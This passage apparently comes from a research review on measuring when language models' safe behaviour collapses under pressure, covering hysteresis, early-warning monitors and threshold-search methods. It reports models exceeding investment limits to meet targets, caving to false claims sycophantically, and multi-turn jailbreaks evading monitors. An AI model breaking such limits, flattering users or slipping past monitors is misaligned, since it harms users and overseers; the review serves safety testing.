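| o3-mini | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |

In control runs with a fixed target, no model broke either rule in any of the 30 periods, which rules out the passage of time as the explanation for the rule-breaking. PropensityBench's main results lack this comparison. In a separate set of single decisions about the same investment limit, all eight models refused when a user openly asked them to exceed it. When given only a return target, two of them exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time.

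Ling and colleagues describe the change as abrupt, but acknowledge that the abruptness follows from raising the target in steps. They didn't test a series of targets just above and just below what the rules allow, so the width of the transition is unknown. A higher target also didn't always produce more violations, since Qwen3-Max broke the investment limit less often after the target rose again.

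There is still good reason to expect a sharp change near the point where an agent can no longer reach its target legally. Before that point, it has little reason to break the rule, so repeating the test at attainable targets may never produce a failure. Testers can often calculate this point from the rules and the task before running any model, then test on both sides of it. The calculation can't predict what a model will do there. GPT-5.4 broke the investment limit every time its target required it, but never paid less than the minimum wage.

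## Does safe behavior return when the pressure stops?

A steep decline in safe behavior and a tipping point can look the same while pressure rises. Lowering the pressure distinguishes them, because a model with hysteresis keeps failing at pressures where it previously behaved safely.

### Two states and two thresholds

Suppose a hypothetical model's log-odds of an unsafe reply are −10 plus the current pressure, plus another 8 if its previous reply was unsafe. If the model has been safe so far, its chance of an unsafe reply reaches 50% when the pressure rises to 10. After an unsafe reply, the extra 8 keeps the chance of another above 50% until the pressure falls to 2. At a pressure of 6, the chance is 1.8% after a safe reply and 98.2% after an unsafe one. At that pressure, the model would give about 56 safe or 56 unsafe replies in a row, on average, before switching, so we can't tell from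 the pressure alone which kind it is giving.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands has two such thresholds. Its water was clear until phosphorus from sewage and farmland built up in the 1960s. The underwater plants disappeared when the phosphorus concentration rose above 0.20 milligrams per liter. The plants returned only when it fell below 0.10, partly because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept the water murky (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*).

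*Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) accepts any of four results as conclusive evidence that a system has two stable states: the threshold is different when pressure rises than when it falls, the system fails to recover from a brief disturbance, different starting points lead to different lasting states, or identical copies end up in different states by chance. Of the 35 experiments it reviews, 13 showed two stable states, 8 did not, and 14 were unsuitable, mostly because they were too short.

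In a short experiment, a system that recovers slowly can look as if it won't recover at all. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, call hysteresis "a defining signature of bistable systems", but warn that a state that looks stable may be temporary, even if it lasts a long time. Testers who lower the pressure on a model therefore need to wait at each level before they conclude that the model is stuck in unsafe behavior.

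### Asking a model to start over

*Reset Is Not Recovery*, by Adi Shnaidman, is the most direct study of what happens after pressure on a language model ends. It tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and the harder exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong answer in advance. A simulated user argued for it over three turns, tentatively at first and with complete certainty by the end. Shnaidman then applied one of nine recovery operations.

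The main measure is the hysteresis gap:

gap = probability of the wrong answer after recovery − its probability in a clean conversation

The clean probability is subtracted because some wrong answers are fairly likely even without pressure. The table gives the average probability of the wrong answer for two of the models. "Reset" means that the user asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer factually.

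| Model and benchmark | Clean | Under pressure | After reset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 |

On TruthfulQA, pressure shifted the larger model at least as much as the smaller one, but only the larger one recovered after a reset. Llama-3.1-8B even overcorrected, with a gap of −0.058. How easily a model yields to pressure therefore doesn't predict how well it recovers.

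Shnaidman tested seven models on two benchmarks, for 14 pairs in total, and counted a model as recovered on a benchmark only if it met five conditions. For example, the gap had to be within 0.025 of zero, and accuracy could be at most one percentage point below its clean level.

| Recovery operation | Earlier conversation | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | Kept | 2 of 14 |
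| User admits the claim was wrong | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| System prompt warns against unsupported claims | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| Model is told to check the facts first | Kept | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Restated question, with user claims excluded | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Fresh prompt | Removed | 14 of 14 |
| Reset request alone | Removed | 14 of 14 |

The verbal repairs look slightly worse when judged by the strict conditions than by the gaps. Qwen2.5-7B had almost no gap on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy after a reset was 66.6% instead of 70.0%, so it didn't count as recovered. A looser rule changes little, since each verbal repair still restored only 3 of the 14 pairs.

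The ninth operation kept the whole conversation and added trusted evidence for the right answer. Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after an ordinary reset. This shows that a model can overcome the earlier pressure without losing the conversation. However, the evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real system would first have to find reliable evidence.

### Is this really hysteresis?

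The gap measures a real problem but doesn't prove that there are two stable states. A model's weights don't change during a conversation and store nothing between calls, so the model produces each reply from the text it receives. A reset request adds an instruction against the pressure but doesn't remove it, because the false claims are still in the prompt. In Lake Veluwe, by contrast, the phosphorus had actually fallen. When Shnaidman removed the earlier conversation, all 14 pairs returned to their clean behavior, as we would expect if the models had no second stable state.

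Shnaidman also removed the user's messages one at a time for five pairs with large gaps. The average gap was 0.462 with all three messages, 0.408 without the most forceful one, 0.278 with only the tentative one, and 0.001 with none. So the first message adds 0.277 to the gap, the second 0.130 and the third 0.054. These shrinking increases resemble the effect of in-context examples more than a switch between two states. However, an average over many questions could hide switches on individual ones.

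Controls show that the content of the conversation matters more than its length. Across all 14 pairs, the gap after a reset was 0.303 following pressure and −0.007 following neutral messages of the same length. A single neutral mention of the wrong answer left a gap of 0.165, more than half the gap left by three rounds of argument.

Even after an ordinary correction, the original claim can still influence a model. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested this with short texts that, for example, put a meeting on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of nine models, the old value still affected later predictions, multiplying its odds against the correct value by roughly 2 to 10. In six models, blocking the answer's direct access to the old statement didn't help, but blocking all later text from accessing it did. The old value had reached the answer through the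 words in between, including the correction itself. This may be why telling a model to ignore a claim often fails.

The order of information can affect a model's performance even without pressure, though this effect falls short of hysteresis. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro equivalent information in different orders for writing, planning and coding tasks. It succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when an ambiguous request came first. Lin and colleagues note that the difference may partly reflect a tendency to favor recent text.

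Hysteresis is possible when a system stores something that changes slowly. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent a numerical mood that carried over between turns. The mood fell along one path and recovered along another, and the paths were further apart when the mood changed more slowly. An agent without a stored mood showed no such difference, by construction.

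### The model's own earlier answers

A conversation also stores its transcript. If a model's unsafe replies make further unsafe replies more likely, the conversation could have two stable states even though the model's weights never change. Paige and colleagues explain that this kind of positive feedback is necessary for multiple stable states but doesn't guarantee them.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* can't show whether such feedback occurs, because its transcripts contain both the user's claims and the model's earlier answers, and Shnaidman acknowledges that either could have caused the gap. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) makes feedback plausible. In about 14% of the turns it examined, models relied too heavily on their own earlier replies, for instance by sticking to an approach after the user had tried to correct it.

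Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) found in *Knowledge After Collapse* that recovery varies widely between models. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pushed a false answer for up to four turns. When the model first adopted the false answer, they saved the conversation and tested several continuations of it separately.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Correct afterwards, history kept | Correct afterwards, fresh conversation |
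|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The wording of the final question also differs between the last two columns, so the conversation history may not explain the whole difference. Still, most of these models usually returned to the right answer even when the false one remained in the transcript. Six models accessed through online services, most of them larger, also showed no general benefit from a fresh start. After 87 collapses, they gave 79 correct answers with the history and 75 without it.

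In a stricter comparison, Dutta and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B the same final question after 46 collapses. The model was correct 16 times with the full history and 42 times when the history contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgment. With the pressure removed but the model's original correct answer kept, it was correct only 23 times, even though no false claim remained. The final prompt told the model to disregard earlier claims, which may have led it to disregard its own correct answer.

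Failing to answer correctly after a reset also doesn't always mean that the false belief has persisted. Across five models, 58 of 126 answers with the full history were not correct. Of those 58, 20 endorsed the false claim and 36 hedged or declined to answer.

The comparison suggested earlier would give a model the same message after a history of safe replies and after a history of unsafe ones. Continuing both conversations under the same pressure would then test for two states. A lasting difference in the model's behavior would be evidence of two states, while one that faded would indicate only a temporary memory.

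### Refusals can persist too

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly one reply predicts the next. They gave three open models (8 to 20 billion parameters) conversations made of similar questions and recorded whether each reply was a refusal. They did the same for sycophancy and hallucination (false answers to factual questions).

The first measure adds the probability that a behavior occurs again after it occurred in the previous reply to the probability that it stays absent after it was absent. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the behavior never changes. On one set of harmful requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying, so the sum was 1.57.

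The table compares the main results with two controls. The first shuffled the questions so that neighboring ones were unrelated. The second, run only on Llama-3.1-8B, compared the model's replies to the same question after different previous replies.

| Behavior | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57–1.59 | 1.04–1.09 | 1.05–1.17 |
| Sycophancy | 1.14–1.33 | 1.06–1.12 | 1.13–1.20 |
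| Hallucination | 1.12–1.13 | 1.00–1.01 | 1.03 |

Refusal carried over most strongly in the main test, but the controls suggest that much of this came from the similarity between questions, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one whatever it said before. With the question held fixed, refusal carried over no more strongly than sycophancy, though the model's earlier answers still had some influence.

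The second measure is the angle between a model's average activations at the start of replies that show the behavior and at the start of replies that don't. It was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with greater persistence (rank correlation 0.78). Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap" but acknowledge they haven't shown that the angle causes the persistence. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but left the angles nearly unchanged, so a large angle is not enough to make a behavior persist.

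The influence also fades quickly. In the simple model behind the first measure, a sum of 1.57 means 57% of a reply's influence remains after each turn, leaving about 6% after five turns and 0.4% after ten. A run of compliant replies would last about three turns on average, compared with 56 in the imaginary two-state model.

Carry-over can protect a model as well as harm it, because an early refusal may make later ones more likely. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier refusal of an unrelated request lowered later compliance in seven of nine models and raised it in the other two. An earlier harmless exchange lowered compliance in all nine, so part of the protection may come from having any previous exchange. Clearing a conversation to remove a false claim could therefore also remove text that was helping the model refuse.

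## Are there warning signs before a collapse?

If a model's safe behavior collapses in a true jump, tests at pressures below the jump give no information about it. Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem because they can't push a lake or an ocean current past its threshold to see what happens. Instead, they study how a system that still seems healthy recovers from small disturbances.

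### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A system approaching a collapse can take longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. It behaves like a ball in a bowl that is gradually getting flatter. After each knock the ball takes longer to roll back, and it wanders further from the bottom because the next knock arrives before it has recovered from the last.

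The simplest model of it is a linear equation. If x is the system's distance from its usual state, then:

change in x per unit of time = −c·x + random disturbances

Here c is the recovery rate. If the disturbances have strength s, two formulas follow:

variance of x = s²/(2c)

correlation between x now and x after a time d = e^(−c·d)

The second quantity is the autocorrelation. As c falls toward zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. With s² = 2, for example:

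| Recovery rate, c | Time to recover halfway | Variance | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 0.99 |

The recovery rate reaches zero at a tipping point, where the stable state disappears. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyzes the standard case, in which this rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to that point. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, it doubles only after the system has covered three-quarters of the distance.

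### How the theory can fail

In a system with many variables, the warning may come very late. A measurement usually mixes the variable that is losing stability with others that aren't, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the steady fluctuations of the others can hide the change. Suppose an observer would notice a 50% rise in variance. That rise appears with 44% of the original distance to the tipping point left if the measurement contains only the variable losing stability, but with less than 3% left if the other variables contribute nine-tenths of the variance at the start. An observer who sees no warning therefore can't conclude that the system is far from tipping.

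A random shock can also push a system out of a state that is still stable. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) notes that small disturbances may be enough when a tipping point is near. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show why slow recovery is a poor measure of this risk. In their one-variable example, when a quarter of the distance to the tipping point remains, the system recovers half as fast as it did at the start, but the barrier keeping it in place is only an eighth of its original height. The chance of escape depends exponentially on that height, so it can become large while recovery still looks fairly normal.

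Warning signs can also be false alarms. Chekroun and Lucarini analyze a system of two variables that has constant recovery rates and is not approaching a tipping point. Its variance still rises about a thousandfold and its autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, because the interaction between the variables makes disturbances grow for a while before they die away.

### Looking for slower recovery in a language model

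The theory also assumes that the system recovers much faster than the pressure on it changes. A conversation in which the user adds a new argument every turn probably violates this assumption. And if a model had a constant 3% chance of giving way on each turn, nothing would change before the failure that could serve as a warning.

An exploratory study looked for warning signs in 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of them the model had to avoid contractions, and in the other 12 a user tried to make it break safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. The study classed 20 of these failures as sharp. They occurred most often near turn 10, and the study found no rise in variance before them.

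This is weak evidence on both points. The study recorded activations only every five turns, from turn 5 to turn 30, so a gradual change over four turns could look sudden. Dialogues that failed near turn 10 had only one or two readings before the failure, too few to show whether fluctuations were growing.

Activations at turn 5 predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether a dialogue would eventually break. All 12 safety dialogues broke, so the prediction could be tested only on the 14 contraction dialogues, 9 of which broke. The activations predicted 10 of the 14 correctly, one more than always guessing "break" would. Combining two of the model's 80 layers raised this to 12 correct (85.7%), but there are more than 3,000 pairs of layers, so some pair would probably do well by chance. We also don't know whether other models behave the same way.

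Unlike ecologists, testers can copy the system they study, so they could run a better experiment. They could hold the pressure constant, add one small disturbance to many copies of the same conversation, and count how many turns the model takes to return to its usual behavior. Repeating this at higher pressures would show whether recovery slows.

### Do small concessions predict collapse?

A partial concession would be a simpler warning sign. In the long arguments that Tang and colleagues ran, a falling strength score did not reliably predict collapse, but their appendix gives more detail.

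The paper tracks erosion events and soft caves. An erosion event is a fall of at least two points from the best score in the previous two turns, or a score of 1 or lower for two turns in a row. In a soft cave, the model drops the correct claim without asserting the false one. The appendix defines lead time as the number of turns from the first soft cave to the collapse, but most collapses had no soft cave and therefore no lead time.

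The appendix counts the conversations that contained each kind of concession. Adding up its figures for the four commercial models gives:

| Questions and concession | Present in collapsed conversations | Present in conversations that held | Collapse rate when present | Overall collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, soft cave | 26% | 74% | 62% | 82% |
| Facts, erosion event | 89% | 94% | 81% | 82% |
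| Stereotypes, soft cave | 32% | 54% | 28% | 40% |
| Stereotypes, erosion event | 85% | 68% | 45% | 40% |

An alarm triggered by every erosion event would have falsely flagged 94% of the factual conversations in which the model held its position. Soft caves were more common in conversations that held, but this doesn't mean that conceding protects a model, because those conversations ran for all 25 turns and had more chances to include a concession, while many of the others collapsed within ten. The appendix's definition of an erosion event also includes a sudden fall from 4 to 0, so some erosion events may be the collapse itself.

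We therefore can't tell from these totals whether a concession raises the immediate risk of collapse. To find out, we would need to compare the chance of collapse on the turn right after a concession with the chance on the same turn without one.

A safe first reply is also weak evidence that later replies will be safe. In *TAF-MED* (2026), users told eight models that they intended to treat themselves, then sent two follow-up messages. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. First replies were more useful for comparing models. Ranking the models by first-turn safety gave a similar order to ranking them by later collapse (rank correlation 0.81), though 4 of the 28 pairs changed order.

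### A failure under way or a failure to come

An alarm can prevent a harmful reply only if it goes off before the reply begins. After that, it can only cut the reply short. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard accuracy score can hide this difference in timing. The paper studies replies that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach a length limit. This repetition isn't a safety failure, but it starts at an identifiable token.

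AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failed reply above a randomly chosen healthy one. A rule that only checked whether a reply had reached the length limit had an AUROC above 0.998 on all three models tested. But it was useless as a warning because it typically triggered about 3,000 tokens or more after the repetition had started.

De Negri and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations at each token. They chose a threshold at which about 5% of healthy replies would trigger an alarm. The table compares the probes with alarms that went off at random.

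| Model | Probe's first alarm came before the repetition | Random alarm came before the repetition | Median time of the probe's first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99, but only two usually gave a warning. The warnings also depended on the kind of prompt. Llama's warning rate fell from 59% to 20% on prompts from sources the probes had not been trained on.

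Park and colleagues measured the margin between compliance and refusal at each token. This margin mainly indicates that a failure is already under way. Before the model had written anything, the margin ranked a successful attack above a failed one only 68% of the time, compared with 77% after five tokens. In failed attacks, refusal words usually overtook compliance words early in the reply, while in successful ones this happened late or never.

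Park and colleagues turned this into a rule that makes the model stop and refuse if refusal words haven't become more likely than the alternatives within five tokens. Across four models and three kinds of attack, the rule cut the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. But it made no difference on any of the four models when the attack was spread over several turns, the case closest to a long conversation.

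The rule stopped none of the plainly worded harmless requests. This is puzzling, because a normal helpful answer has no obvious reason to favor refusal words early on. The rule stopped 46.0% of harmless requests formatted like attacks. A stricter version, which also required a sign of harm before the reply began, stopped only 12.6% of them.

The right number of tokens to wait also varies between models. In *TrajGuard* (2026), models' activations at the end of an attack prompt often looked like those for harmless prompts, then moved toward the harmful region as the reply progressed. This shift took more than 37 tokens to appear in Llama-2-7B but appeared almost immediately in Vicuna-7B. Monitoring a model's position on the Assistant Axis is similarly limited, because the position mostly reflects the user's latest message and is better for detecting drift that has already happened than for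 predicting it.

### Warnings that build up over a conversation

Weak signs from several turns may add up to a useful warning. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, estimate a risk score from the model's activations before each reply and convert it to log-odds. They then keep a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + this turn's log-odds − the average for harmless conversations)

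The total stays near zero in a harmless conversation but climbs during an attack, and an alarm goes off when it reaches a set level. If the total is high but below that level, a small network simulates the next three turns twice, once with harmful user messages and once with harmless ones. A large difference between the two simulations also triggers the alarm.

On three sets of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, this method warned an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply. Five ordinary filters that judged each turn separately warned 0.07 to 0.89 turns after that reply. Removing the running total made the warning on the main set earlier (1.49 turns ahead instead of 1.11) but raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

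Even a false-alarm rate of 7.9% may be too high in practice. The method caught 88.7% of attacks on that set, so if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 89 false alarms for every attack it caught. The method also learned from examples of attacks, so it may be detecting where a hostile user is heading more than how close the model is to behaving unsafely. It might not give any warning when a sincere user gradually pushes the model into unsafe behavior by accident.

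Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose tracking three things across a session: how far the topic has moved from where it began, how much sensitive information the model has revealed, and whether it is refusing less often. They tested this mainly on 1,200 artificial eight-turn sessions. A weighted sum of the three signals had an AUROC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. One reason is that some harmless sessions discussed famous people such as Marie Curie, and the names and places in them looked like personal information revealed by the model.

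A small trained network did much better, with an AUROC of 0.99 on the artificial sessions. A network trained only on artificial sessions reached 0.92 on 972 conversations from human sources, though each had only three user turns. The attacks and the harmless conversations in that set came from different collections, so differences in style may explain some of the score. When Mishra and colleagues trained a version of the network on four kinds of attack and tested it on a fifth, the average AUROC was about 0.65.

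The refusal signal is especially doubtful. It relies on keywords, and in a check of 200 turns its labels matched a dedicated safety classifier's only 11.5% of the time. A falling refusal rate could still be a useful warning, but this test didn't measure refusals well enough to tell.

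## How can a threshold be located with few tests?

No warning sign yet shows reliably that a collapse is near, so testers can only find a model's threshold by raising the pressure until the model fails. Running 100 trials at each of 50 pressure levels would take 5,000 trials for a single question. Researchers who study human perception face the same problem because their volunteers get tired, and they have developed methods that find a threshold with far fewer trials.

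### Choosing what to raise

A tester first needs a pressure variable whose values have a natural order, such as the number of turns, examples or dissenting peers. Kinds of argument have no such order. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often models that handle both images and text adopted a user's wrong answer. When the user pushed only once, models adopted it 58% of the time on average if the user plainly stated it, 45% if the user appealed to authority, and 40% if the user appealed to what other people think. When the user kept pushing, the appeal to other people worked better than the appeal to authority. If a tester ranked these arguments from weak to strong, the shape of the response curve would depend on the ranking.

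The tester also has to be able to repeat the same pressure. Each trial therefore needs a fresh conversation and, as far as possible, the same wording, so that two trials at 10 turns differ only because of the model's randomness.

### A coarse sweep, then a fine one

The next step is to try a few widely spaced levels of pressure and check that failures become steadily more common as pressure rises. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* did this for agents that must track a changing situation. It measured capability, not safety, but the same procedure would work for a safety test.

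The researchers first piloted each environment with ten runs per level on two models. They chose an environment for the main experiment only if success changed steadily in one direction and, for both models, dropped by at least 20 percentage points between some pair of neighboring levels. Only one environment passed, a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers. They then tested puzzle sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 things to keep track of, with 100 runs per combination of settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5 and never at size 20 or above, so the transition had to lie between 5 and 20. Using a finer scan, they estimated the critical size at 14.04. The same procedure gave 18.94 for GPT-4o mini, 15.56 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B.

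At 100 runs per size, testing every size from 5 to 40 would take 3,600 runs. Testing in two stages, first the four widely spaced sizes and then the nine sizes between 10 and 20, would take 1,300.

The critical sizes are less exact than they look. A puzzle can't contain 14.04 things, so the decimals must come from interpolation, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals. The researchers also chose this puzzle partly because success dropped steeply in the pilot, so the main experiment is better evidence of where success drops in this puzzle than of how common steep drops are.

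### Four numbers that describe a curve

Perception researchers summarize results at several pressures with a psychometric function. It originally described how often a person detects a stimulus, such as a faint pattern, as the stimulus gets stronger. For unsafe behavior, the formula is:

probability = floor + (1 − floor − lapse rate) × F

F = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (pressure − midpoint)))

The floor is the rate of unsafe answers without pressure, including safe answers that a judge wrongly marks as unsafe. The lapse rate is the share of answers that still count as safe however high the pressure gets. The name comes from people who miss an obvious stimulus, perhaps because they blinked. F is the standard sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the midpoint.

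Perception researchers often call the midpoint the threshold, but the rate of unsafe answers there can differ from 50%. Suppose the floor is 2%, the lapse rate 40%, the midpoint 10 and the slope 0.5. At a pressure of 10, only 31% of answers are unsafe, and the rate doesn't reach 50% until 13.1. There is no 1% point, because the rate is already about 2% without pressure.

Ignoring lapses can badly distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give an example with six blocks of 50 trials in which the observer blinks on the last trial, at the highest intensity, and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to reach 100%, this one mistake reduces its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit allows a lapse rate of up to 6%, the slope is 1.062.

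They point out that tests with yes/no answers have the same problem at the bottom of the curve. If a tester assumes a floor of zero, one false alarm by an automated judge at low pressure can make the fitted curve much too flat. This error matters most for rare failures. With a midpoint of 10, halving the slope from 1 to 0.5 leaves the 50% threshold at 10 but moves the 1% point from 5.4 to 0.8.

Fitting all four numbers at once is difficult because several different curves can fit the same data about equally well. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these functions, shows that a change in the midpoint, slope or lapse rate can make up for a change in the others. Testers should therefore run some trials at zero pressure to measure the floor, and some at very high pressure to measure the lapse rate.

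### A staircase, trial by trial

A tester who wants only the 50% threshold can use an up-and-down staircase, raising the pressure by one step after each safe answer and lowering it by one step after each unsafe answer. The method was first used to test explosives, as Minard notes in *4525 Estimates of Dose Response using the Dixon Up-and-Down Method* (2020).

Suppose a tester runs a scripted argument for a fixed number of turns, then asks one question and scores only that answer. The hypothetical model being tested has a threshold of 12 turns, and its log-odds of an unsafe answer rise by 0.5 per turn. The tester starts at 4 turns and changes the number of turns by two at a time.

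| Trial | Turns | Chance of an unsafe answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | Safe |
| 2 | 6 | 4.7% | Safe |
| 3 | 8 | 12% | Safe |
| 4 | 10 | 27% | Safe |
| 5 | 12 | 50% | Safe |
| 6 | 14 | 73% | Unsafe |
| 7 | 12 | 50% | Unsafe |
| 8 | 10 | 27% | Safe |
| 9 | 12 | 50% | Unsafe |
| 10 | 10 | 27% | Safe |
| 11 | 12 | 50% | Safe |
| 12 | 14 | 73% | Unsafe |

The staircase changes direction at 14, 10, 12, 10 and 14 turns. These reversals average 12 turns, which is the true threshold, though 12 real trials would rarely give such an exact estimate. A tester who can score every reply doesn't need a staircase, because one long conversation shows when the model first fails. Survival analysis can combine the results of many such conversations.

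Averaging reversals is simple but not very reliable. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that the starting level strongly biases the average when there are fewer than 20 reversals. They used a staircase only to choose the trials and then fitted a curve to all the answers, but still concluded that 20 trials per condition had been too few. *Characterizing Suprathreshold Auditory Function*, a hearing study, also preferred a fitted curve because averaging reversals is less precise and prone to bias.

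### Why rare failures need a different search

A staircase settles around a 50% failure rate because a step up and a step down are equally likely there, so few of its trials fall where failures are rare. The imaginary model fails 1% of the time at 2.8 turns, and all 12 trials were longer than that.

The results don't determine the 1% point indirectly either. A model with the same threshold of 12 turns but log-odds that rise by 2 per turn would have its 1% point at 9.7 turns. The 12 results above are about five times as likely under this steeper curve as under the one in the table.

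Making the steps up and down different sizes changes the rate of unsafe answers at which a staircase settles. It settles where the chance of an unsafe answer times the step down equals the chance of a safe answer times the step up. A staircase that settles at 10% unsafe answers therefore needs a step down nine times as large as its step up, and one that settles at 1% needs a step down 99 times as large. If pressure is measured in conversation turns, the smallest step up is one turn, so a staircase aimed at 1% would have to drop at least 99 turns after each unsafe answer.

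Medical researchers often use a biased-coin method instead. *A randomized trial to determine the minimum effective lidocaine volume* describes it. Applied to a language model with a tolerable failure rate p, the method lowers the pressure one step after each failure. After each success, it raises the pressure one step with probability p/(1 − p) and otherwise leaves it unchanged. That probability is 1/9 for a target of 10% and 1/99 for a target of 1%, so at 1% each step up takes 99 safe answers on average.

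In *A Monte Carlo simulation study comparing the up and down ...*, Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues (2023) simulated searches for the dose of an anesthetic that works for 95% of patients. This is like looking for a 5% failure point, except that failures become rarer as the dose rises. The ordinary staircase always underestimated the dose. The biased-coin method did fairly well from a low starting dose, but from some higher ones 50% to 90% of searches produced no estimate. It also needed 100 patients, while a Bayesian method needed 20 to 50 on average and caused fewer failures. When the success rate rose only slowly with dose, every method missed the 95% dose.

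### Using every earlier result

A biased-coin design uses only the latest result, and *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* gives this as the reason for its low efficiency. Bayesian adaptive testing uses all the results so far to choose the next pressure. The tester starts with a set of possible curves and a probability for each, updates the probabilities after every trial, and picks the pressure with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the remaining uncertainty.

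Suppose the tester thinks the gradual curve and the steep curve from the example above are equally likely. Both predict 50% at 12 turns, so a trial there can't distinguish them. At 10 turns, the gradual curve predicts an unsafe answer 27% of the time and the steep one 1.8%. An unsafe answer would raise the probability of the gradual curve to 94%, while a safe answer would raise the probability of the steep curve to only 57%. Trials at 10 or 14 turns are the most informative, so this method would avoid 12 turns, the pressure that an ordinary staircase keeps returning to.

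The calculation becomes slow when there are many possible curves, and always choosing the best single next trial can work poorly over a whole series. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to choose trials and update the estimates almost instantly. The network can focus on chosen parameters of a psychometric function, so a safety tester could use it to target the slope and floor. But Bayesian testing considers only the curves that the tester includes. If they are all smooth, the trials may never be chosen to check for a jump.

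### Searching for a steering strength

Binary search is faster still when each measurement is precise. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used it to compare steering methods at equal coherence, since almost any method can express more of a trait if the text is allowed to become less coherent. They started with steering strengths from 0 to 10 and measured average coherence at the midpoint. If coherence was above the target, such as 80 out of 100, they kept the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. They then estimated the trait score at the target by interpolating between the measurements with the nearest coherence above and below it.

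Each of their measurements averaged 200 responses. Binary search would be risky with only one response per measurement. If the imaginary model gave an unsafe answer at 10 turns, which happens 27% of the time, the search would discard everything above 10, including the true threshold, and never go back. A staircase can recover from an unlucky answer like this.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for thresholds in hundreds of steering directions. They took the directions from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate features. For each feature, they tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. They steered only toward refusal, so these are not thresholds for unsafe behavior.

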